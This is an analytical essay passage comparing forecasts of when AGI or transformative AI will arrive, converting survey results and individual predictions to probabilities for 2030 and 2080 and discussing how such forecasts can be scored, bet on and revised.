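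Another question in the same survey is closer to a forecast of transformative AI. Panelists rated the impact AI will have had by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. Together, these give a 35% chance of an impact at least as large as agriculture's, compared with 20% for AGI by 2039. Some of the difference may come from comparing an average with a median, but it also suggests that many panelists think AI could transform the world before most of their colleagues would call it AGI.

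### Allowing for the date of the statement

ESPAI's latest forecasts date from December 2024, and they gave some probability to 2025 and 2026. Anyone who thinks the event hasn't happened yet has to take that probability out and scale up the rest:

updated probability = [F(t) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)].

Here F is the old cumulative distribution, s is today and t is the date in question. If an old forecast gave 5% by the end of 2026 and 15% by the end of 2030, the updated figure for 2030 is 10/95, or about 10.5%. If the same forecast gave 60% by 2080, the 2080 figure falls only to 58%.

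For the 2024 round of ESPAI, Portfolio gives only the years in which the average curves reach 50%. We can estimate the rest by assuming the curves have the same shape as in 2023. The wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 24 years to 18, so we shorten all the other waits in the 2023 forecast by a quarter. The HLMI curve then reaches about 7% at the end of 2026 and 20% at the end of 2030. If HLMI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the updated probability for 2030 is 13/93, or 14%. For FAOL, the same steps reduce 6% to 4%.

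The formula assumes that the forecaster has learned nothing except that the event hasn't happened, which is rarely true. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, gives median dates for AGI of December 2030 for Daniel Kokotajlo and January 2035 for Eli Lifland. By AGI they mean AI that can match the best human experts in almost every kind of intellectual work. A year without AGI would, on its own, lower Kokotajlo's probability of AGI by December 2030 from 50% to about 43%. But other evidence in 2026 moved his forecasts earlier. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that between January and April, his median for the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's August update moved its forecasts slightly earlier again.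 So Kokotajlo's probability today is probably higher than 43%.

### The forecasts on one scale

The first table shows what each forecaster said. The row for AI safety leaders comes from a February 2026 survey for the Summit on Existential Security, with 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers. The years in that row are those named by the middle half of the group.

| Forecaster | Event | Date of statement | Condition | What they gave |
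|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | HLMI | December 2024 | No major disruption to science | 50% by 2042 |
| ESPAI | FAOL | December 2024 | None | 50% by 2098 |
| LEAP experts | Most panelists agree AGI exists | April–May 2026 | None | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065, 80% before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Same | April–May 2026 | None | 40% by 2047, 80% before 2100 |
| AI safety leaders | AGI | February 2026 | Unclear | 25% by 2028–2032, 50% by 2032–2037 |
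| Kokotajlo | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | January 2026 | Unclear | 50% by December 2030 |
| Lifland | Same | January 2026 | Unclear | 50% by January 2035 |
| Scott Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2026 | None | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | AI and robots able to do nearly all valuable work, widely deployed | 2023 | None | 0.4% by 2043, 41% by 2100 |

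It is unclear whether Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for deliberate slowdowns, because the AI Futures Project hadn't settled this in January. In August, the group admitted that its documents had implied that its forecasts allowed for them, while some of its forecasters were assuming there would be none. All of its forecasters now make that assumption.

The second table converts these answers. The bounds follow from the answers alone. The other figures assume a constant hazard between the points given, and for ESPAI they also use the shape of the 2023 curves. The figures for 2080 assume no arrival by the end of 2026, which changes each by at most two percentage points. A dash means the forecaster gave no later point from which to interpolate.

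| Forecaster | 2030, bounds | 2030, as stated | 2030, if not here by end of 2026 | 2080, bounds | 2080, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, HLMI | under 50% | 20% | 14% | over 50% | 74% |
| ESPAI, FAOL | under 50% | 6% | 4% | under 50% | 40% |
| LEAP experts | under 20% | 7% | 6% | 60–80% | 70% |
| LEAP superforecasters | under 40% | 10% | 9% | 40–80% | 70% |
| AI safety leaders | under 50% | 19–39% | 15–33% | over 50% | – |
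| Kokotajlo | 50% | 50% | 43% | over 50% | – |
| Lifland | under 50% | 32% | 27% | over 50% | – |
| Alexander | 25–50% | 37% | about 30% | over 75% | – |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | under 0.4% | under 0.4% | under 0.4% | 0.4–41% | 29% |

The dashes show a gap in what people publish. Forecasters who expect AGI soon tend to give a median and perhaps one or two points around it, but they say little about what happens if they are wrong. Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI is 2030, did give a range in January 2026 for superintelligence, a more advanced stage than AGI. His 10% point was 2027 and his 90% point was 2195, so he left a 10% chance that superintelligence would take more than 169 years or never come.

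Metaculus's two events don't fit on this scale because a system might pass their fixed tests many years before it could do the work the other forecasters have in mind.

### Dates without probabilities

Company leaders usually name a date. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI could come within two to three years. He had said five to ten years in December 2025, and around 2030 or possibly sooner in May. The middle of his range moved about four years earlier between December and October.

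If "two to three years" is Hassabis's median, he gives AGI more than a 50% chance by 2030. But it may be the date he thinks most likely, which can differ from the median by years. In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's most likely scenario has AGI in 2031, but his median is 2034 because his curve has a long tail of late dates, which moves the median later without changing the most likely year. If "could" means only that the date is possible, Hassabis's statement is compatible with almost any probability.

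The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, is bolder. The last of its nine predictions for the coming year, published on 8 October 2026, is just "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that the prediction doesn't define AGI. Someone who accepts the Cybernews poll's definition might say it has already come true, while someone who uses LEAP's might have to wait another thirty years for AGI.

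That poll of 103 researchers defined AGI but asked when it would arrive, not how likely it was by a given date. The answers Playtech reports add up to 66% who thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, while 3.9% thought it could never be built. Like the figures in Michie's poll, the 66% is a share of respondents, not a probability.

The most official statement gives no probabilities and no date for transformative AI. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to review, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Nearly every forecaster in the table could agree with that, including Kokotajlo and those who gave 0.4%. A government can use the statement to identify what to prepare for, but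 not to decide how to divide its budget among the three possibilities.

### What has happened since the surveys

ESPAI's respondents answered almost two years ago, before much of the current evidence existed. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the respondents' median date for AI solving a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may need years to confirm the proof.

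LEAP's answers, collected in the spring, were partly out of date before the survey closed. Panelists forecast the longest METR time horizon, a measure of task length, that AI would reach at 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The expert median was 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR's results gained a new model with a time horizon of 3.1 hours.

Since then, the strongest evidence for early dates has come from inside AI companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. It concludes that people should take seriously the possibility that AI research will be fully automated within a few years, but gives no probability. By November, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026),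 OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. A workday of AI effort isn't necessarily worth a human one, and both figures are the companies' own measurements, so neither shows directly how much research has sped up.

A reader can estimate how much such news should change an older forecast. Suppose the news is three times as likely to appear if AGI arrives by 2030 as if it doesn't. The LEAP experts' updated 6% corresponds to odds of about 0.068. Tripling those odds gives 0.20, or a probability of 17%. Their probability for 2080 would rise only from 70% to about 74%, because most of it comes from the chance that AGI arrives after 2030. To reach Kokotajlo's 43% for 2030, they would have to think the news about eleven times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't.

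The factor of three is invented, and some of the autumn's news lowers the probability of AGI by 2030. The heads of leading companies have called for a slowdown, which makes AGI by then less likely in any forecast that counts such slowdowns, as LEAP's does. A careful reader would still expect LEAP's experts to give a higher number for 2030 today than they did in May, but won't know how much higher until the Institute asks them again.

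### How much disagreement is left?

ESPAI and LEAP forecasts differ much less than their headline dates of 2042, 2098 and 2050 suggest. Pooling ESPAI's two events, as Adamczewski recommends, gives about 9% by 2030 and 57% by 2080. These are averages, whereas LEAP reports medians. If switching to the median had the same effect as in the 2023 data, ESPAI's 2024 medians would be roughly 5% and 64%, close to the LEAP experts' 6% and 70%. Some of the agreement may be coincidence, since ESPAI's events include physical work and its respondents answered sixteen months earlier.

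The gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project doesn't close in the same way. Kokotajlo's event requires more skill than LEAP's, because the AI has to match top experts and not just the 90th percentile. His probability should therefore be lower, but it is seven times as high. LEAP's event could come later, though, because the system also has to be on sale within the cost limit and most of the panel has to agree that it qualifies. If these requirements added two years, the fair comparison would be with Kokotajlo's probability for the end of 2028, which is about 24%, still four times LEAP's figure.

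The remaining difference in conditions can't easily explain the gap either. If Kokotajlo's 24% is conditional on nobody slowing AI down, and LEAP's 6% covers all futures, the two would match only if war, regulation or the companies' own caution delayed AGI past the deadline in about three-quarters of the futures where it would otherwise have come in time. Few people think a slowdown is that likely or that effective.

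So most of this gap is a real disagreement about how fast AI is improving, and it also appears in forecasts of nearer milestones. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, which surely has to do far more, was mid-2028. LEAP's superforecasters put the eight-hour milestone at 2028, two years earlier than the experts, although the two groups' dates for AGI differ by only three years. People can therefore compare these groups on questions that will be answered within a year or two, long before the AGI forecasts can be checked.

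LEAP's experts and Kokotajlo disagree more about the probability of AGI by 2030 than by 2080, whatever number he would give for 2080. Their probabilities for 2030 differ by 37 percentage points. LEAP's experts give about 70% for 2080, so even if Kokotajlo were certain of AGI by then, the gap would be about 30 points.

With the sceptics included, the 2030 column runs from under 0.4% to 43%, a range of about 43 points and a factor of more than a hundred. For 2080, the estimates and bounds run from 29% to over 75%, which is at least 46 points but might be only a factor of three. Forecasters therefore disagree about equally on the two dates in percentage points, but far more about 2030 in ratios. The ratio matters more to someone deciding whether a risk in the next four years deserves any attention. The difference in percentage points matters more for a decision that pays off only if AGI arrives,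 such as some fifty-year investments.

The source of the disagreement also changes between 2030 and 2080. Switching from ESPAI's HLMI question to its FAOL question lowers the 2030 probability by ten points, much less than switching from Kokotajlo's forecast to LEAP's. The same change of question lowers the 2080 probability by 34 points, more than the largest possible gap between LEAP and Kokotajlo. So when comparing forecasts for 2030, readers should look first at who made them, and for 2080, at exactly what the question asked.

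### Who is in each group, and what do they stand to gain?

The middle half of the AI safety leaders' median years for AGI spans only about five years, from 2032 to 2037. In ESPAI's 2023 survey, the middle half for automation of all tasks or jobs ran from around 2045 to after 2120. Different definitions may explain some of this difference, since the safety leaders' definition of AGI required something like 90% automation and ESPAI's questions required full automation. But people who expect AGI at the end of this century, or never, have little reason to spend their careers preparing for it, so a group chosen from those who do will agree with one another whether or not they are right.

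Recruiting by topic has a similar effect. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) sought a range of views for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and invited critics as well as supporters. Yet seven of their 25 interviewees came from literature searches for phrases such as "intelligence explosion", and ten came through personal connections and other participants' recommendations. Another 157 people declined or didn't reply. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, which is informative about people who already work on or write about the subject, but not about AI researchers in general. Within the sample, researchers from leading AI companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did, which matters for reading ESPAI because its respondents are mostly academics.

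Employees of AI companies also expect much more from AI than the public does. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports two surveys from August 2026, one of 1,334 Anthropic staff and one of 10,980 American adults. Among staff, 91% expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by then, while American workers expected 28%.

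Such a gap could have several ordinary causes. People who doubt that AI will amount to much are less likely to apply to Anthropic. Staff also see models before the public does, and writing software is easier to automate than nursing. The surveys give some evidence that the two groups' experience differs. Among staff, 59% said that tasks took them a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of adults who use AI at work. Anthropic could estimate how much of the gap comes from who applies by surveying new employees in their first week and again a year later.

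Money can influence what people say in public even when it doesn't change what they believe. One of Field and colleagues' interviewees, a startup founder, said that AI companies have to raise another $20 billion every year, so they must manage their investors' expectations. An early date for AGI helps with that. In the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, one critic argued that these incentives make company leaders' dates weak evidence, and recommended expert surveys instead. But people with no money at stake also choose the number that suits their argument. The critic quoted 2116, the later of the two dates from the ESPAI survey, and left out 2047, the one most newspapers quote.

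Tom's Guide reports a different motive for Hassabis, who acknowledged using urgent language partly to get governments, economists and the public to take AGI more seriously. Someone with that aim might mention an early date that he thinks possible and leave out the later ones. His "two to three years" may still be right, but it is better read as closer to the early end of his range than to the middle.

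Fundraising can't explain every early forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast for an independent research group and have no AI model to sell. Their reputations are tied to *AI 2027*, their earlier scenario of very fast progress, so they might find it harder to move far from that scenario. But in 2025 they moved their dates later, in 2026 they moved them earlier again, and they published both changes.

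Sceptics also have reputations to protect. Field and colleagues note that AI research is known for failing to deliver on big promises, so a professor who predicts AGI by 2030 risks looking naive to colleagues, whereas predicting 2080 carries no such risk during her career. Superforecasters earned their title mostly on questions about world politics that closed within a year or so, where expecting little change is usually a good rule. That habit could lead them to underestimate a fast-moving technology. LEAP's panelists answer a long survey every month, and Todd, who joined in August 2025, describes his own forecasts as rushed.

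Nobody will reward or embarrass today's forecasters for their answers about 2080, so most of their incentive to be accurate comes from wanting to be right.

Some forecasters in the table also rely on one another's views, so their rows shouldn't be treated as independent. Alexander writes that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and sides with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's earlier ones, which is largely why his 30% for 2030 is close to Lifland's 27%. Kokotajlo chose a slower growth rate for one of his model's main inputs partly because Lifland and another researcher he respects thought growth was slower. The safety leaders probably read all three. Averaging the rows would count the views of a small circle of people several times and make them look like a broad consensus on something between 20% and 40% by 2030.

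## How far can these probabilities be trusted?

Even a real consensus among forecasters could be wrong. To measure their accuracy, we have to compare their probabilities with what happens, usually by using a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a penalty.

### How scoring rules work

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gave 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome, so the same forecaster scores 2.30 if the event happens and 0.11 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better under both rules.

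Both rules reward honest numbers. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, her expected Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't affect the second term, and the first is zero only if she states what she believes. The expected logarithmic score is also lowest when p equals q. The table shows the expected penalty for someone who believes the probability is 10%.

| Probability she states | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
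|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | infinite |
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.100 | 0.36 |
| 40% | 0.180 | 0.55 |

The Brier score hardly distinguishes 1% from 10%, so it gives forecasters little reason to think carefully about small probabilities, which many of them give for 2030. The logarithmic score penalises forecasters much more for saying 1% when the probability should be higher, but a single answer of 0% can permanently ruin a forecaster's record if the event happens.

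### What 2030 can settle and 2080 can't

Suppose one forecaster gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and another gives it 40%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the evidence favours the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.5, because the first gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 60%. If it has arrived, the evidence favours the second by a factor of 4. A reader who initially trusted them equally should then place 60% of her trust in the first forecaster if transformative AI hasn't arrived, or 80% in the second if it has.

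Many questions of this kind would provide much stronger evidence. If the two forecasters gave 10% and 40% on ten independent questions and one of the ten events happened, the evidence would favour the first forecaster by a factor of 1.5⁹/4, or nearly ten to one. But transformative AI arrives only once, so a forecaster's track record has to come from other questions.

Scoring a forecast against a single date also penalizes near misses. Zhang and colleagues point out that if an event happens a week after the deadline, a forecaster who thought it likely by then looks badly wrong. They recommend asking for a whole probability curve, which can be compared with the date the event happens.

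Forecasts of transformative AI by 2080 can't be scored soon enough to help anyone decide whom to believe now. We can score them before the end of 2080 only if transformative AI arrives earlier, say in 2035, and then whoever gave the highest probability will get the best score. Any early scoring would therefore cover only futures in which the people who gave high probabilities were right.

A conditional forecast can also be scored only if its condition holds. If a nuclear war ended research in 2045, before HLMI had arrived, forecasts made under the continuity clause would be void. Forecasts that assume nobody slows AI down are even easier to void, because a forecaster whose date passes can blame almost any delay. She could prevent this by specifying in advance how long a delay must be to void the forecast.

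### The milestones from 2016

The 2016 round of ESPAI asked researchers about 32 narrower tasks, and Levermore (2023) checked which of them AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. The survey had asked when a leading lab would be able to build a system for each task within a year, so he allowed a year for building and used the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey rather than 6.5. He judged that AI had achieved ten of the tasks, while the median forecasts implied about nine. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Lengthening every predicted wait by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.27, and shortening them by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29. So as of early 2023, the forecasts did not seem to have been systematically too early or too late.

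However, a score of 0.21 shows less skill than the comparison with 50% suggests. Giving every task a 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22, so most of the researchers' success came from getting the overall number about right. They did have some idea of which tasks would come first, since AI achieved four of the eight tasks they had given at least a 50% chance, but only six of the other 24. Levermore tested this by shuffling the forecasts among the tasks once, which gave a score of 0.31, but the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

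His method was somewhat harsh on the researchers. If they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, he counted it as 10%. His judgements were also partly subjective, and his 90% range for the number of tasks achieved ran from 7 to 15. He thought AI had progressed faster than researchers expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

Levermore scored only the answers to the fixed-probabilities questions. The earliest date in the fixed-years questions was mid-2026, ten years after the survey. He compared the two forms' ten-year forecasts for ten tasks, and the fixed-years forecasts were later for five, earlier for two and the same for three. For writing a top-forty song, the median fixed-years answer was a 27.5% chance within ten years, while the median fixed-probabilities answer was ten years for a 50% chance. If AI could do this by mid-2026,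 the 27.5% forecast has a Brier score of 0.53 and the 50% forecast has 0.25. If it couldn't, the scores are 0.08 and 0.25. Someone could now score both forms on all the tasks, which would help ESPAI's organisers decide whether to keep weighting them equally.

In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) reports a Brier score of 0.22 for his own predictions about AI in 2017. He did best in areas he knew well and where he could extrapolate numbers. He did worse when he relied on a few optimistic experts or a vague sense that a field was "hot". His score isn't directly comparable with Levermore's, because some sets of questions are harder than others.

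### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts. According to Murphy and colleagues, most of the superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of an earlier US government tournament. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, and the organisers gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

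The median forecasts in the table come from Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. For the AGI question, forecasters predicted whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. "Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn an old Atari game.

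| Group | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 | Median year for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 21% | 75% | 2060 |
| All experts | 3% | 46% | 85% | 2046 |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 |

Only five AI experts answered the AGI question and nine the other, so their figures could easily have been different with other participants.

In a follow-up survey, some participants gave incoherent forecasts. They estimated the probability that world output would at some point rise more than 15% above its previous yearly peak. The median for 23 AI experts was 15% by 2070 but only 5% by 2100, so at least some of them must have given the later date a lower probability, even though anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The superforecasters' median also fell, from 3.8% to 3%. These were careful people who had just spent months forecasting, so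 ordinary survey respondents probably make such mistakes too.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

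| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 21% | 9% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 25% | 7% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 44% | 20% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 9% | 2% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But general improvements in language models affected all four, so the combined factor may be little larger than the factor for a single question.

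The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. The experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. However, the typical participant did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend, and the median of everyone's forecasts didn't clearly beat that rule either.

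The AGI question resolves in 2030, but if AGI hasn't arrived by then, we would learn almost nothing about which group forecasts better. Superforecasters gave that outcome a 99% probability and AI experts gave it 91%, so the evidence would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09.

### Does missing benchmarks mean that AGI forecasts are too slow?

LEAP's panelists have made similar errors more recently. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, they forecast AI's best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed. A reader of the article noted in a comment that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved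 five, while the 14% forecast amounted to about two. Each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points, which makes the miss look more dramatic than it was.

Before the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey had closed, AI had almost reached the panel's end-of-year forecast for METR time horizons.

If forecasters' dates for AI benchmark scores were too late, their dates for AGI are not necessarily too late as well. Suppose a forecaster expected AI to reach some benchmark score in five years and HLMI to arrive in 20, and AI reached the score after one year. How much should she change her date for HLMI?

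- If all AI progress is five times as fast as she thought, HLMI should take four years instead of 20.
- If AI made a single unexpected jump worth four years, it should take 16.
- If the benchmark was easier than she thought and has little to do with HLMI, it should still take about 20.

She can't tell from the benchmark result alone which of these is right. Companies also try to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks, and some test questions end up in their training data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites research in which GPT-4 guessed missing answer options in MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that its training data may have included some of the questions. MMLU was one of the benchmarks on which the tournament's forecasters underestimated AI progress, so part of their error may have been about the test rather than about AI.

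Researchers' forecasts for specific milestones can change without a similar change in their forecasts for HLMI. Zhang and colleagues found that the date for a 50% chance of AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in their 2019 survey. Over the same period, the date for human-level AI moved from 2058 to 2060, although the definitions differed slightly. Epoch AI found that people with early and late dates for HLMI were about equally good at predicting benchmarks, which also makes a direct inference from benchmarks to HLMI dates hard to defend. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run risks.

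Still, it would be odd to leave forecasts unchanged after forecasters in both the tournament and LEAP erred in the same direction. Their errors concerned mathematics, language and programming, whereas Levermore found slower progress than expected in robotics. The errors are therefore a stronger reason to move forecasts earlier for AI that can do non-physical work, such as LEAP's AGI, than for ESPAI's events, which also require physical work. But AI that can do AI research might later speed up robotics, so forecasts of ESPAI's events should move somewhat earlier too.

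### What revisions show

Another way to judge forecasts before the event is to see how they change. A coherent forecaster's present probability must equal the average of her possible future ones, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she expected next year's news to raise her probability from 20% to 30%, she would already have reason to give 30%.

Suppose she gives transformative AI a 20% chance by 2040. She thinks there is a 25% chance of a breakthrough next year, which would raise her probability to 50%. Without a breakthrough, she would lower it to 10%. The weighted average is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10%, which equals her current 20%. She will probably move down, but the possible rise is three times as large as the possible fall. Several small moves in the same direction can therefore be coherent.

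Median years don't have to follow the same rule. If the chance of transformative AI arriving in any given year, given that it hasn't already, is always 2%, the median is always about 34 years away, so it moves one year later every year that AI doesn't arrive. So if the median did move later at this rate up to 2015, as was Muehlhauser's rough impression, that isn't a sign of bad forecasting.

ESPAI's dates have moved the other way. In the 2016 survey, the average curve for HLMI reached 50% after 45 years, in 2061. If the wait had stayed the same, the 2024 survey would have given 2069, but it gave 2042. The date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 18 years earlier over the next two rounds. The date for FAOL was still moving later in 2022, so the surveys showed no clear trend at that point.

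Repeated moves in one direction may mean people are reacting too slowly to news. For instance, researchers might have kept adjusting their forecasts for several years after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as they got used to what it could do. But the moves could also reflect several separate surprises. If up and down were equally likely each time, three moves would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

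Extrapolating the revisions would be a mistake. The forecast wait for HLMI fell from 24 years to 18 in the 14 months between the last two survey rounds. If it kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero in mid-2028, but the drop measures a change in opinion, not how much of the work AI companies completed. A reader with good reason to expect an earlier date from the next survey should use an earlier date now.

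Two surveys allow comparisons of the same people's answers over time. Zhang and colleagues matched the answers of 49 people who took part in ESPAI in 2016 and answered again in 2019. Their combined date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change wasn't statistically significant. In LEAP, the Institute compared answers about AI's impact by 2040 from 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. The experts' average rating rose by 0.20 points on the Technological Richter Scale, and the superforecasters' by 0.39. These averages include many changes in opposite directions, with 15% of participants raising their rating by more than a point and 11% lowering it by more than a point.

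Crowd forecasts moved earlier too. Hadshar gives Metaculus's October 2022 medians as 2028 for its weaker definition of AGI and 2040 for its stronger one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says both forecasts have since come down to about five years from 2025. Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. We would expect the forecasts of someone who responds to news to move in both directions, but these moves don't show that any of the dates was right.

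### Betting on superintelligence

A forecaster who bets on a prediction loses money if it is wrong. According to *Timeline of AI timelines*, Elon Musk predicted in 2022 that AGI would arrive by 2029, and the AI critic Gary Marcus challenged him to bet $100,000. For someone as rich as Musk, that sum is too small for his response to reveal much about his beliefs.

Grilo (2025) made a more detailed offer in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*. If Metaculus decides by the end of 2028 that superintelligent AI exists, Grilo pays $10,000, adjusted for inflation. Otherwise, the other person pays him the same amount in January 2029. The bet looks attractive to anyone who gives superintelligence by then more than a 50% chance.

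But money may be worth less after superintelligence arrives, or the winner may be dead. One commenter who expected superintelligence to be bad news described the choice as being dead with $10,000 or alive and paying it. Let v be the value of the winnings in that future, compared with their value today and allowing for the chance that nobody pays. The bet is then worthwhile only if the probability of superintelligence is above

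1/(1 + v).

| Value of the winnings | Probability needed to accept |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 91% |

Grilo suggested a later deadline to make up for the lower chance of payment, but accepted that no deadline would satisfy someone pessimistic enough. He also thought people were probably refusing because they didn't really believe in early dates. That inference is weak, as the table shows, because someone who gives superintelligence a 60% chance by the deadline should still refuse if she expects the winnings to be worth half as much.

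The commenter proposed that Grilo pay $10,000 immediately and get back $20,000 in January 2029 if superintelligence hasn't arrived. The other person could spend the money while it still had value. But repaying double after four years is like borrowing at 19% a year. The commenter would have refused those terms but might have considered repaying $15,000, which is about 11% a year. At that rate, people might accept just because they wanted a loan. Grilo would also have to trust the borrower to repay.

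A bet about 2080 would have all these problems for half a century. If a catastrophe ended civilisation, nobody could collect on a bet, so betting can't measure how likely people think that is.

### Paying people to predict other forecasters

The tournament used another way to score long-run forecasts without waiting for the event, called reciprocal scoring. The organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. If everyone expects the others to look for the truth, the best way to predict their answers may be to look for it too. This method can give results immediately, unlike a LEAP-style panel vote on what has happened.

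The method works badly when a forecaster knows something the others don't. If she believes that AGI has a 30% chance by 2030 but expects the other group to say 8%, she earns more by answering 8%. It also rewards mistakes that everyone shares. During the tournament, the standard deviation of superforecasters' estimates of the probability that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists fell by 42%. They may have learned from one another, but the payments also gave them a reason to agree.

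Experts can also misjudge their colleagues' views. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computers capable of subjective experience, based part of participants' pay on how well they predicted their own group's answers. Experts in AI research and policy predicted on average that their group's median probability of digital minds by 2040 would be 32%, but it was 50%. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who misjudged her group by that much could move her answer away from both her own belief and the group's.

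### Scoring the steps along the way

Forecasters can also be tested on indicators that will be known within a year or two, while money still has its ordinary value and the results can still affect decisions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the AI Futures Project's scenario with what had happened by the end of its first year, then used the measured pace to recalculate later dates. After allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, it put "takeoff", a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI research, between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

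The indicator has to be something the forecasters disagree about. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance that by the end of 2028 AI will be able to complete software projects that take several weeks, and another gives 20%. If AI can do this by then, the evidence favours the first forecaster by a factor of 3.5. If it can't, the evidence favours the second by about 2.7. Either result would be stronger evidence than 2030 passing without transformative AI, which would favour a forecast of 10% over one of 40% by a factor of only 1.5.

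Forecasters should also say beforehand how the result would change their probability of AGI, because otherwise they can explain the result away. Suppose the engineer sees a 25% chance that AI can do such projects by the end of 2028 and a 6% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. She might plan to raise the 6% to 18% if AI can do the projects and lower it to 2% if it can't. Those numbers are coherent, since 0.25 × 18% + 0.75 × 2% is 6%. At the end of 2028 we could score her 25% forecast and see whether she changed her forecast for 2030 as planned.
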